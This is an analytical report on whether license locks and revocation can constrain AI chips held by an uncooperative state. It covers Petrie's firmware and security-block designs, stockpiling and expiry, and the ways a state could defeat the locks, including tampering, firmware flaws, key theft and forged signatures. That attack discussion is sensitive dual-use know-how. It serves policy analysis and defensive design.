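# Whether Revocation Can Constrain AI Chips Held by an Uncooperative State

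## What revoking a chip means and when it has any effect

An AI chip is a processor specialized for the arithmetic of machine learning, mainly multiplying large grids of numbers. The H100, a well-known example from the American company NVIDIA, has 80 billion transistors. Developers link such chips in data centers to train and run AI models. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a leading developer using more than 100,000 H100s for training.

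Governments are interested in these chips because they are easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm, but a chip is a physical object, and very few companies can make the advanced ones. The United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022. Export rules apply at the border, but a chip runs for years after crossing it. An authority (a manufacturer, a government or a group of governments) may allow an export, or join an agreement that limits how the parties use their chips, and later want to withdraw permission. It is hardest to say whether it can do so when the chips are in the data centers of an uncooperative state, meaning a government that ignores the authority's orders, bars inspectors and has its own laboratories and engineers.

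Revoking a chip means withdrawing its permission to run, or its standing as a chip that others should trust. People use the word for three different acts: publishing a list of chips that nobody should trust, sending a chip a command to switch off, and declining to renew a license that the chip needs to keep running. Only declining to renew the license affects a chip that its holder has cut off from the outside world. Knowing who signs what, and who checks the signature, helps explain why.

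### Signatures, device keys and attestation

A digital signature is a number that shows who issued a message and that nobody has altered it since. The signer generates a pair of keys, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. Two operations then do the work:

$$s = \mathrm{Sign}(\text{private key}, m)$$

$$\mathrm{Verify}(\text{public key}, m, s) = \text{true or false}$$

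Here $m$ is the message and $s$ is the signature. The check comes out true only if someone with the private key signed exactly this message; changing even one digit of $m$ makes it fail. The scheme depends on the private key being hard to derive from the public key. Checking a signature is arithmetic that requires no secret and no network connection, so a chip can do it offline.

AI chips can use signatures in two directions. In attestation, the chip does the signing. Each chip contains a secret device key, and the manufacturer keeps a record of the matching public key. On request, the chip uses its device key to sign a statement about itself, including facts such as its identity and the version of its firmware (the low-level software that starts it up). Another party can then check that this particular chip produced the statement. The practice is already common. Google uses it to verify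 remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers, as Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers note in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. NVIDIA runs a Remote Attestation Service for its data center chips. The device key can also help check a chip's location. In the version that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply, and the delay gives an estimate of how far away the chip is.

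An operating license is a small file that lets one chip run for a limited time or amount of work. The authority signs each license with a license-signing key that it keeps to itself, and the chip checks the license with the matching public key, the only one of the two keys it holds. The chip's circuits do not run without a license, whereas an attestation is used only by somebody outside the chip, who may never ask for one.

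An operating license differs from an export license, which is legal permission to ship a chip abroad. Chips do not check export licenses, so a government that cancels one after delivery does not change the hardware.

### A chip in a sealed data center

Suppose a state puts its chips in a building that has no outside network connection, is shielded against radio signals, and admits only the state's own staff. The authority then decides to revoke the chips.

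Revoking a chip could mean adding its device key to a revocation list, a published list of keys or devices that others should stop trusting. This changes nothing inside the chip, which still signs attestations with the key. The list matters only to a counterparty, such as a cloud customer, who asks for an attestation, looks up the key and refuses to deal. Nobody inside the sealed building asks for one, because the state's engineers already know whose chips they are using, and the chips compute the same results whether or not their keys are listed. A designer could instead build the chip to read the list and halt if it finds its own number there. But the state's own staff would have to carry each new edition of the list into the building, because nobody else has access.

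The authority could also send an off command, a signed order that makes the chip shut down once it has verified the signature. The state cannot forge this order, but it only has to keep it from reaching the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), which proposes a lock inside the chip, concludes that an off command cannot be relied on to reach a chip that is shielded, disconnected from the internet and hidden somewhere the sender cannot identify. The state may not even need shielding, since it controls the cables and routers between its data centers and the border and can discard any message it chooses. An off command might still shut down the chips that were online when it was sent, but this would probably work only once, because the state would then disconnect the rest.

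Both acts leave the chip running if nothing reaches it. Under offline licensing, the chip instead stops unless it receives new operating licenses. It keeps a count of its allowance, the amount of use left on the current license, and halts when the count reaches zero. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, compares this to a dead man's switch, which stops a train when the driver lets go of the handle. The authority can revoke such a chip without sending it anything, "simply by not re-issuing new licenses," as Petrie puts it. The sealed building no longer protects the state, because the chips inside need new licenses from outside.

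A chip can receive licenses without connecting to a network. In Petrie's 2024 scheme, the owner of disconnected chips sends their identity numbers to the regulator, by email if necessary, and loads the signed files that the regulator sends back. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, also allows for delivery on physical media, and describes the arrangement as a "pause button" that governments could press after the hardware is in place. A state with good security reasons for keeping its data centers disconnected could therefore still take part for as long as the authority approved, but being disconnected would not excuse a missed renewal or protect the state from a refusal.

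Expiry takes time, and how much depends on what the state already has in hand. Say that a chip has $r$ clock cycles left on its current license and $n$ unused licenses in store, each good for $L$ cycles, and that it runs at $f$ cycles a second. After the last delivery it can operate for at most

$$t = \frac{r + nL}{f}$$

seconds. The sample license in Petrie's 2024 paper allows $10^{15}$ cycles. On a chip that runs at 1.7 billion cycles a second, that comes to just under seven days. With a full license loaded and ten more in store, the same chip would run for about 75 days. Petrie saw the problem of stockpiling and suggested that regulators demand an attestation that a chip has used its old licenses before they issue more.

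The authority cannot recall a license it has already delivered, so the size of the allowance determines how quickly it can act. A small allowance makes revocation fast, but it also lets a broken connection or a late courier stop a customer who has done nothing wrong, so Petrie would have licenses last for days. In his 2025 design, the allowance runs down with each operation rather than with time, and is erased when the chip loses power. A state that expected a refusal could therefore keep some of its chips powered but idle and save their allowances for the work it cared about most.

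All this assumes that the chip had a lock before the state acquired it. Petrie thought in 2024 that a firmware update could add licensing to chips already sold, perhaps within a year. But the owner has to install the update, and the inducements he proposed (keeping the warranty and a favorable status for future purchases) would persuade only an owner who expects to keep buying chips. An uncooperative state would not install it. If the state's chips arrived without a lock and it isolates them, none of the three kinds of revocation will stop them.

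### What chips now on sale contain

As of early December 2026, no manufacturer has publicly disclosed an AI chip on sale that needs a renewable government license to run. In August 2025, NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote in the company's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." NVIDIA told Reuters in December 2025 that neither it nor any remote actor could disable its chips through a built-in feature, as reported in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*.

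NVIDIA made that second statement while it was preparing monitoring software for data centers. Customers choose whether to install the software, and according to NVIDIA it reads data from the chips but cannot change how they work. TechSpot pointed out that NVIDIA may therefore be able to see that a chip has turned up in a forbidden region, but has no technical means of deactivating it. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that the company had deployed its Fleet Intelligence technology to help detect and prevent smuggling, but he conceded that no company could stop smuggling alone (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

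A seller has obvious reasons to deny that its chips contain an off switch. A dormant off command could in principle go unnoticed for years, but customers would know about a renewable license because they would have to fetch each renewal, and the first to miss one would find out what the chip does without it.

Several parts of a revocation system already exist. NVIDIA's product brief for the H100 describes a component that checks the firmware's signature before the chip starts and blocks a return to older versions. Petrie inferred from this that the chip had the most important features his 2024 design requires. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, which sells licenses that unlock certain functions of Intel processors, as a licensing system already in commercial use. It shows that a chip can withhold functions until a customer pays, but it involves no government and no customer with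 a national laboratory, so it provides little evidence of how such a lock would hold up against a state.

American lawmakers are concentrating on finding chips. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), identifies location verification as a key proposal for enforcing export controls. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some way of tracking advanced chips, through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) reported that negotiators were still discussing the act as part of the annual defense bill in mid-November 2026, with a final text due in December.

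The bill would not create a power to disable chips. *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the clause it quotes only prevents the act from being read as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism." Under that wording, a manufacturer could still add a license lock voluntarily or because another law required one.

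### The uncooperative state as an adversary

If a future chip did carry such a lock, its value would depend on who was trying to get around it. Aarne, Fist and Withers distinguish three settings in *Secure, Governable Chips*. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and badly want to avoid discovery, as might a company that slightly misstates its reports to a regulator. In a covertly adversarial setting, they spend substantial sums but still want to avoid discovery, as a state-funded smuggling network might. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend very heavily and are "indifferent to this being discovered."

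An uncooperative state falls in the openly adversarial setting, where tamper-evident chips are of little use, though they work well in the other two settings. Altering such a chip leaves traces that an inspector can find, and CNAS considers that sufficient in some cases where occasional inspections are possible. But a state that bars inspectors has no reason to worry about traces, and one that has already publicly defied the authority has little left to hide. The lock would have to be tamper-resistant, meaning hard to alter at all, even for people who have the chips in a lab and as much time as they need. Commercial chip security is not usually designed to meet that standard. Even Petrie's 2025 design, which does account for states, is meant mainly to stop a secret private project with a budget of around $1 billion. Petrie treats a government that openly tries to unlock chips as the more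 ambitious case.

A state may also cooperate with the licensing authority at first and break with it later. While it is still receiving licenses, it has a strong incentive to look cooperative, and it can use that time to study the chips and stockpile licenses.

After the break, the state has four responses, which it can combine. It can isolate the chips so that no command, update or location check reaches them. It can defeat the lock, either by altering the chips or by stealing the keys that sign licenses and firmware. It can accept the loss and rely on chips that nobody else can revoke. Or it can retaliate against the authority's trade, computer networks or armed forces.

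People disagree about which of these responses would succeed, and four positions have emerged. The first is that expiring licenses can stop the chips even in a state that does everything it can to keep them running. The second is that a state that has the chips will break the lock. The third is that revocation works only by getting other parties to refuse to deal with the holder of a revoked chip. The fourth is that nobody should build a way to disable exported chips.

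## The case that expiring licenses can stop an unwilling state's chips

Isolation protects a state's chips from an off command, but it cannot supply them with licenses. Three groups of researchers developed this idea in 2024. At CNAS, Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed a security module on each chip that would block it from operating without an up-to-date license. One of the cases they had in mind was a user who refuses to take part in a legally required check. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, described a similar scheme in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024). Drawing on both reports, Petrie worked out in detail how such a chip would behave. The argument they share has four steps:

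1. A chip does useful work only while it has some allowance left.
2. Only a valid license adds to the allowance.
3. Only the authority can produce a valid license.
4. The authority stops producing them.

Every chip therefore stops once it has used up its allowance and any stored licenses. The state cannot make the authority issue more, so to keep the chips running it must make them work without an allowance, raise the allowance without a license, or forge a license. Most of the detail in the designs is meant to block one of these routes.

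None of these researchers claims that the routes are permanently closed. Petrie concedes that a firmware-only version is "not fully secure," and CNAS thinks existing chip security needs hardening before anyone relies on it against a determined opponent. Their case is mainly that attacks would be expensive to carry out on many chips. For Petrie, the attacks that matter most are those that could be repeated cheaply on thousands of chips. A laboratory might free one chip after weeks of delicate work, but a state that wants to train a leading model needs tens of thousands of chips or more. If each one takes weeks of specialist work, the licenses still constrain the state even though the lock can be broken.

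### How the firmware design works

Petrie's 2024 design adds licensing to a chip's firmware and needs no new circuits. Each license contains a number of clock cycles (ticks of the signal that keeps a chip's circuits in step), the chip's ID number, the license's own ID number, and the authority's signature over the other three. Petrie chose to count cycles because every chip can already do so and because they track running time closely. The design is meant only to turn chips on or off, so the chip doesn't need to identify what kind of program it is running.

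When the chip starts, it first checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware, a step known as secure boot. This prevents the owner from loading firmware that leaves the licensing out. The firmware then looks for a license in the chip's non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off, and makes four checks:

- The chip number on the license must match the chip's own number. Otherwise one license could unlock thousands of chips.
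- The license number must be higher than that of any license the chip has used before.
- The number of cycles must be reasonable. A negative number, for example, fails.
- The signature must verify with the authority's public key. That key is part of the firmware, so an owner who swapped in a different key would change the firmware and fail secure boot.

If no license passes, the chip reports that it needs one and does no computation. If one passes, the chip first records the license number as used and then adds the license's cycles to its allowance, so that an interruption between the two steps wastes the license instead of leaving it free for reuse. While the chip runs, it subtracts the cycles it uses. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another license.

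The subtraction is only useful if the chip keeps comparing its meter with the allowance, and an owner might look for a way to run programs without that comparison. Petrie proposes tying the comparison to operations the chip must perform often and that are hard to disable. An owner could also interfere with the meter. Chips usually have several clocks, so the firmware could compare their readings and discard the remaining allowance if they don't match.

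Petrie would have a regulator decide whether to grant licenses, because a manufacturer might avoid refusing a customer for fear of bad publicity. The manufacturer could still distribute the signed files from its existing servers, but the regulator could revoke the licenses for a state's chips without the manufacturer's agreement.

Firmware often has bugs, and secure boot does not remove them. Secure boot accepts any release the manufacturer has signed, unless the chip has already updated to a newer version and blocks the older one. One flawed release could therefore let an owner bypass the licensing for as long as the owner declined to update. While the state still wants licenses, the authority can require an attestation that each chip has the latest firmware before it issues the next license. Once the authority refuses to issue more licenses, it loses that leverage. The state will keep the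 last version it installed, and its engineers can search that version for flaws for as long as they like.

### Remembering which licenses a chip has used

A chip must remember which licenses it has used, but its owner can usually rewrite ordinary flash memory. The state could copy the memory's contents before the chip used a license, restore them afterwards, and have the chip accept the same license again. Signing the record of used licenses would not prevent this, because the old record would also have a valid signature.

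Petrie would use eFuses instead. These are tiny links inside a chip that it can burn once and cannot restore, and manufacturers already use them to stop a chip from going back to old firmware. If the chip burns one link for each license, the count can only go up. But Petrie thinks that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of spare links, which limits the number of licenses it can use in its lifetime. If a chip has to last $D$ days and can record $B$ licenses, each license must last at least

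$$L = \frac{D}{B}$$

days. With 100 links and a working life of five years, that is 1,825 / 100, or about 18 days. Petrie's sample license, which lasts about 6.8 days, is too small for such a chip, because 100 of them would run out in less than two years. A chip with only 30 spare links would need licenses of about two months.

Restarts make this worse because the chip loses the rest of its current license whenever it powers off and burns another link when it starts again. A compliant customer who restarted each chip once a month would use two 18-day licenses per chip each month, or 120 over five years, which is more than the chip could record. The authority would have to make the licenses even longer, and an uncooperative state could use the extra days to keep computing after a refusal.

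Petrie suggests a different method for chips without suitable memory, and he built his second design around it. At start-up the chip generates a random number, which the owner sends to the regulator to sign. The chip accepts only a license for the number it has just generated, so it does not need a record of old licenses.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

In the firmware design, one program does all the checking, so an attacker only has to defeat that program. Petrie's 2025 design spreads the checking over thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls a simple but necessary part of the chip's work, such as some of its additions or a switch that sends data left or right according to the first digit of the data's address. A block without authorization stops doing its job, and the errors spoil the whole computation.

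Renewal goes through the following steps:

1. Each block generates a nonce, a random number of 128 binary digits.
2. A small processor on the chip collects the nonces and passes them to the owner, who sends them to the authority.
3. The authority signs each nonce with its license-signing key and sends the results back as licenses.
4. Each block checks that its license is for its current nonce and that the signature is valid. The factory has built the public key into the circuit, where software cannot replace it.
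5. If the license passes, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.

Each operation that the block permits lowers the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops the logic it controls. Every block starts at zero when the chip powers on. Nothing between the block and the authority has to be trustworthy. The state can build its own equipment to carry the nonces and licenses, but changing a single digit of either in transit produces a license that fails. The main version of the block also contains no secret for the state to read out, because it checks licenses with a public key, which cannot be used to make them.

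Petrie argues that this reverses the usual position in computer security, where the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once. Here the attacker has to get past the blocks one after another without damaging the ordinary circuits next to them. Petrie says in one passage that the attacker must get past every block, and in another that the attacker must get past the majority. The number probably depends on what the blocks control, because software can route work around a disabled arithmetic unit more easily than around a disabled switch that all the data must pass through.

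The blocks would take up little of the chip. Checking a signature requires about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie rounds this up to 40,000. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, the share is

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 40{,}000}{80{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.005 = 0.5\%$$

The arithmetic is right, but it gives the blocks' share of the chip's transistors. Their share of the area would be the same only if designers could pack them as tightly as everything else. The figure also leaves out the wiring and the circuits that collect the nonces, though even several times this figure would be acceptable. Fitting thousands of extra circuits into a layout that engineers have already tuned for speed would be harder, and Petrie would put them where signals arrive earlier than they need to.

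The state might wait for a block to repeat an old nonce so that it could reuse an old license. Petrie estimates that a million chips might use 36 trillion licenses in five years. (This assumes two licenses a day for each of 10,000 blocks per chip. His footnote lists 1,000 blocks, which would give a tenth as many licenses.) With 128-bit nonces, the chance that a new nonce matches any of the old ones is about one in $10^{25}$. A state that could generate a billion nonces a second would wait around 300 million years for a match.

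That holds only if the numbers are random, and a state might be able to bias the circuit that generates them. It might also know of a secret weakness in the signature method. Petrie would therefore put several kinds of block on the same chip. Some would make their nonces from a block number and a counter instead of a random number, which would take about 2,000 one-time memory bits for daily licenses over five years. Others would share a secret key with the authority, and some would use no cryptography at all.

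A block of that last kind would hold 10,000 secret bits, with a copy at the authority. Its nonce would specify 50 of them, and those 50 bits would be the license. After about 100 licenses, the state would have seen at most half of the secret. To forge the next license, it would have to guess around 25 bits, which could take up to 33.5 million attempts. If the block enforced a one-second wait between attempts, trying them all would take about a year. A state that found a flaw in one kind of block would still have to get past the others.

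### Stockpiles and the delay before shutdown

Ten of Petrie's sample licenses last 68 days if the chip runs continuously. But those licenses are measured in cycles and have no calendar date, so a state could switch a chip off, keep the ten files, and use them years later. A state with 100,000 chips and ten licenses for each could run them all for 68 days, or it could divide them into ten groups and run one group at a time, which would keep 10,000 chips running for almost two years.

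Putting an expiry date on each license would stop a state from stockpiling them, but the chip would need a clock that the state could not stop or set back, with its own power supply for when the chip was off. Petrie (2024) instead proposes that the chip attest that it has used its old licenses. This requires the state's cooperation only while the state still wants licenses and so has good reason to cooperate. If each chip may hold only one spare license, a state can run its chips for at most two full licenses after a refusal, or 13.6 days with the sample license.

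Nonces limit stockpiling more directly. The authority cannot sign a nonce that the block has not yet generated, so it cannot issue next month's licenses in advance, even by mistake. A state can stockpile only the allowance inside chips that are switched on, and a power failure erases that.

Even so, each valid license adds to the allowance, and Petrie's description sets no ceiling on it. A state that expected a dispute could request new licenses every hour and build up months of use in its running chips. The authority could limit how often it answers, but the random number in a request does not prove which chip sent it, and the main type of block has no secret to sign it with. The state could therefore present ten requests from one chip as requests from ten chips. To ration licenses by chip, the authority would also need attestations made with each chip's device key. Alternatively, a designer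 could set a maximum allowance in the block itself, which would be simpler and would not depend on the state's honesty.

The table shows how license length affects an uncooperative state and a compliant customer under the firmware design. It assumes that each chip may hold one spare license, runs continuously and never restarts.

| Length of each license | Licenses needed in five years | Longest a state can run after a refusal | Interruption that a compliant customer is sure to survive |
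|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,825 | 2 days | 1 day |
| 6.8 days | 268 | 13.6 days | 6.8 days |
| 18 days | 100 | 36 days | 18 days |
| 61 days | 30 | 122 days | 61 days |

For the embedded design, Petrie would also have satellite links or couriers ready as a backup. That would not help a customer who lost power during the interruption, because the blocks would restart with no allowance and the chips would stay idle until new licenses arrived. An authority could treat customers differently, giving a trusted ally enough licenses for two months and a doubtful customer enough for two days, as long as the chips could record that many.

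Short licenses also create a lot of traffic. A data center with 100,000 chips and 10,000 blocks on each would need a billion licenses at every renewal. If it renewed daily, the authority would have to average about 11,600 signatures a second for that site alone. O'Gara and colleagues list licensing hundreds of thousands of chips as an open research question.

A security-minded customer might also object to sending nonces out of a disconnected data center. Random numbers look just like encrypted data, so a disloyal employee or a hidden circuit could use them to smuggle out secrets. Petrie puts the nonces at about 10 kilobytes per chip, although 10,000 nonces of 16 bytes each would come to 160 kilobytes. Petrie acknowledges the smuggling worry, which gives a state a defensible reason to reject such chips long before any dispute begins.

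### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

RAND divides a licensing system into licenses, meters and throttling actions. A throttling action is what the chip does without a valid license, and it need not be a complete halt. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that in RAND's version, a chip whose license expires falls to 1% of its computing performance. At that speed, a 30-day training run would take 3,000 days, or more than eight years. A state with 100,000 chips with expired licenses would have at most the equivalent of 1,000 working ones.

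A designer could also slow just one function, such as the transfer of data to memory. RAND's list of what a license could count includes running time, energy, data transfers and the multiplications that dominate AI work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a budget of arithmetic operations, so that developers would need renewed approval for training above a certain scale. An idle chip would not use up this budget, but it would probably keep using up a budget of clock cycles until somebody switched it off.

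Slowing a chip is less disruptive for a compliant customer whose renewal is late, because their work would run slowly but might not crash. Against an uncooperative state, it looks weaker than Petrie's embedded design. A slowed chip still works, so the state only has to remove the limiter, whereas the calculations in Petrie's chip fail without authorization.

RAND compared its scheme to Intel On Demand, which sold access to accelerators, specialized circuits for jobs such as moving data. The accelerators were built into the Xeon server processors that customers bought, but they stayed off until the customer paid, either once or according to use. The pay-per-use version is the closest commercial parallel to a chip with an allowance.

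The parallel is now somewhat weaker. Ansari still described the product as "commercially viable" in April 2026, but TechSpot reported that Intel had archived its supporting software on November 10, 2025. Intel had also removed most of the documents from its website, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* concluded that the company had abandoned the product. Customers had complained about paying again for circuits they already owned. There is no sign that Intel gave up because people were breaking the lock, but customers had little need to break it, since their processors still worked if they declined to pay.

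### Development times and what exists so far

In 2024 Petrie estimated that engineers could produce a rough version of the firmware in three months and a sturdier one in six, and that manufacturers could put it on chips within a year. He expected a hardware version to take two to four years. CNAS estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years, mostly to make the hardware hard to alter. Ansari, citing the CNAS study, adds four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. A company that started in December 2026 would therefore finish development between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, and licensed chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

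Petrie allowed a year for the firmware version, counted from when a company decided to build it. Far more than a year has passed since he made that estimate, and no manufacturer has disclosed such a version. This doesn't show that he was wrong, because no company has announced a decision to build one. CNAS had recommended that the government encourage manufacturers by promising easier access to export markets for chips with specified security features. It also argued that the features could stay unused on the chips until a government needed them. Starting early matters with an uncooperative state, because chips that arrive there without a lock will never get one.

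Another reason for urgency, according to Ansari, is that licensing can cover all the most advanced chips only while a few companies in a few allied countries make them. That period may be about as long as it takes to develop and spread the licensing hardware. If an uncooperative state learns to make comparable chips first, it can do without the licensed ones.

As of April 2026, Ansari rated embedded off-switches as still requiring research and development, a category for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Ansari also found that hardware proposals tend to be least mature where treaties would rely on them most.

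*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, November 2026) reports a related experiment with a gate that lets an accelerator run only jobs that a separate authority has approved. The gate sits on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits an engineer can rearrange after manufacture. The authority encrypts each job together with a sequence number. The gate holds the job back until it has verified all of it, and accepts only a number higher than any it has accepted before. It then marks the approval as used and starts the accelerator itself. Petrie's firmware design uses the same rule about numbers.

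El-Hadedy tested the gate with a small language model that sends 210 jobs to the accelerator each time it runs. The gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 that El-Hadedy had altered or repeated, and it added only about ten microseconds to the start of a job. El-Hadedy also proved that the release logic behaves as intended for every possible input. This is good evidence that a circuit can enforce single-use approvals against hostile software while slowing jobs only slightly. However, the gate is not a license lock for an AI chip, and El-Hadedy excluded physical attacks. A reset erases the gate's secret key and its memory of past jobs, so somebody trustworthy must control the reset and the configuration, but a state controls both in its own data center. Petrie's security blocks would handle a reset better, since their main version holds no secret key and restarts with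 an allowance of zero, but nobody has publicly shown them working in an AI accelerator.

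## The case that a state holding the chips will break the lock

An uncooperative state could take its locked chips apart in its own laboratories. It could ruin hundreds of them while learning how the lock works and keep engineers on the problem for years, and nobody could prosecute the people involved. Skeptics of chip licensing doubt that any lock would hold for long under those conditions.

Three months after CNAS and RAND published their proposals, security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) argued that they closely resembled digital rights management, the copy protection that media companies put on consumer devices. In both cases a seller tries to control what people do with a machine they physically possess. Rohlf argued that attacks on hardware are "usually not insurmountable" for a state that can obtain large quantities of the devices. A state would probably also extract the firmware, search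 it for flaws, and target the source code and the computers of the engineers who wrote it.

CNAS had cited the iPhone's Secure Enclave, which protects secrets on the phone, as a lock with a good record. Rohlf accepted that it has largely held up but doubted that a lock on AI chips would do as well, because a state would invest far more in defeating an export control than anyone invests in unlocking a phone.

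The comparison with copy protection also has a weakness, because computing power can't be copied the way a film can. Somebody who defeats the protection on one copy of a film can share the film with everyone. A state that frees one chip has only one working chip, and it can free the rest only by repeating the work or by finding a method that carries over. Rohlf drew the same distinction, noting that an attack would be very cheap if every chip had the same firmware flaw, but could cost much more if the attacker had to extract a different key from each chip with custom equipment. Rohlf's condition for a useful lock was that an attack should be extremely costly and that its cost should rise at least in proportion to the number of chips.

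### What existing chip security covers

Chips now on sale are unlikely to meet that condition against a state. Manufacturers designed the chips' security features for cloud computing, where several customers share the same machines. According to Ansari, RAND cautioned that these features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack." (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip most AI developers use.) RAND also called for more research on keeping such mechanisms secure "even when in the physical possession of an adversary."

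*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) describes a similar gap in commercial trusted execution environments, the parts of a processor that protect code and data even from the machine's owner. Their makers don't promise that they will withstand physical attacks. Some users therefore run them only in a cloud provider's building and trust the provider to keep attackers out. This safeguard fails against an uncooperative state that holds the chips in its own data center, because the state controls who has physical access to them.

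According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), the designers of FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware, did not explicitly have state attackers in mind. O'Gara and colleagues point out that much of the research on tampering concerns smart cards and other low-power devices. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so its enclosure must let heat out without giving an attacker a way in. Some proposed enclosures would disable the chip when they sensed a break-in, which makes false alarms expensive. With one false alarm per chip every hundred years, a compliant customer with 100,000 chips would lose about 1,000 a year.

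Supporters of new security hardware largely accept this case for the chips on sale today. *Faster AI diffusion through hardware based verification*, from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes tamper-proof enclosures and warns that without them there are many low-cost ways to undermine security and monitoring. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* works with existing chips but requires guards, access controls and inspections rather than relying on seals or hardware signing keys alone. An uncooperative state would refuse those conditions. The dispute is therefore about locks that nobody has yet put into an AI chip.

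### Attacks that a state must repeat on every chip

A state could try to alter a chip's circuits, disturb the chip so that a security check gives the wrong result, or read out the secrets stored inside it. These attacks work on one chip at a time.

Ansari divides attackers into three tiers according to how far they could go:

- Companies that want to avoid licensing costs or reporting rules would mostly look for weaknesses in software, and current techniques can in principle stop them.
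- Well-funded groups outside government could also attack chips physically, but only selectively.
- States have laboratories that specialize in finding out why chips fail, and these could edit circuits, probe chips or reverse-engineer a whole design.

Even so, Ansari argues that a state could not unlock its chips this way in bulk, because working on thousands of them individually is "economically implausible even for highly capable actors."

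Ansari gives no time or cost per chip, so it is worth trying some numbers. If a state has $N$ chips, each needs $h$ hours of work, and $b$ workbenches run day and night, the whole job takes

$$t = \frac{Nh}{24b}$$

days. For 10,000 chips at 10 hours each on 20 benches, that is

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 10}{24 \times 20} \approx 208$$

days. The inputs are only illustrative, since nobody has published a measured time for freeing a licensed AI chip. But under these assumptions the attack looks feasible for a state. It would get back 48 chips a day from the start, and with 200 benches it would finish in three weeks. It could also develop the method while it was still receiving licenses, so that only the repetitive work remained when the authority refused to renew them.

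Whether the cost is implausible depends on what the chips are worth to a state that may be unable to replace them. Even the $1 billion private project that Petrie's 2025 design is mainly meant to stop could spend $100,000 on each of 10,000 chips, the smallest number the design aims to protect. A government that had lost its foreign supply might find that price reasonable. Ansari's claim therefore holds only if each chip takes much longer than ten hours or most chips do not survive the work.

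Petrie aims for both. With 10,000 security blocks on each chip, even one minute per block would add up to about a week per chip. Freeing 10,000 chips on 20 benches would then take nine and a half years. Each alteration could also damage the ordinary circuits nearby. If an attacker has a probability $p$ of getting past one block without ruining the chip, and the attempts are independent, the chance that the chip survives $n$ of them is

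$$P = p^n$$

If an attacker gets past each block with probability $p = 0.999$ and a chip has $n = 10{,}000$ blocks, only about one chip in 22,000 would survive. If the attacker had to get past only half the blocks, about one in 150 would survive. A state that raised its success rate per block to 0.99999 would save about 90% of its chips even if it had to get past all 10,000 blocks. The design's strength therefore depends heavily on how reliable a well-equipped laboratory could become with practice, and nobody has published a measurement of that.

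Petrie expects a low success rate for several reasons. The features on advanced chips are smaller than the most common circuit-editing tools can resolve. Designers could place the security transistors next to the ones they control, and duplicate parts of each block so that a single edit would not disable it. Attacks that disturb a chip are usually unreliable even against one check, and here they would have to work on thousands of separate circuits that run their checks at random times. A block could also reset its allowance when it detected a disturbance.

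These defenses have limits against a state. A national laboratory is not limited to the most common tools. O'Gara and colleagues report that the equipment for imaging and editing chips is getting cheaper and that machine learning is helping attackers defeat established protections. Manufacturers also need to inspect and modify chips to find out why some fail, and attackers can use the same methods.

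Ansari also doubts that Petrie's budget of 40,000 transistors per block leaves enough room for protection against these attacks. Makers of smart cards and payment terminals have found that such protection takes considerable space and power. This problem is probably manageable, because even at five times the budget, 10,000 blocks would use only 2.5% of an H100's transistors, though fitting them into the layout would be harder.

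Petrie does not promise that the design would defeat a state, a case he calls the "ambitious threat model." He notes that a state might have helped design or manufacture the chips and might know of unpublished weaknesses in cryptography.

Ansari's own standard for states also requires only that an attack leave evidence for inspectors to find, not that the attack be stopped. That evidence does not help the authority if the state bars inspectors.

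### Attacks that free many chips at once

A state would much prefer an attack it had to develop only once. The table lists the main possibilities, several of which do not require touching a chip.

| What the state obtains | Chips it could free | Main defense |
|---|---|---|
| The license-signing key | All chips that accept licenses signed with that key | Require several parties to sign; use different keys for different batches |
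| The manufacturer's firmware-signing key | Chips with the lock in their firmware | Protect the key; build the lock into the circuits |
| A flaw in the firmware or circuit design | All chips with the same flaw | Independent testing; several different designs |
| A hidden change made during design or manufacture | All chips with the change | Audit the design; take sample chips apart |
| A way to forge signatures | All chips that rely on the broken algorithm | Use several algorithms |

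The license-signing key never enters the state's data center, so having the chips does not help the state find it. To get it, the state would have to break into the authority's systems or recruit someone who works there. If it succeeded, it could issue itself as many licenses as it wanted.

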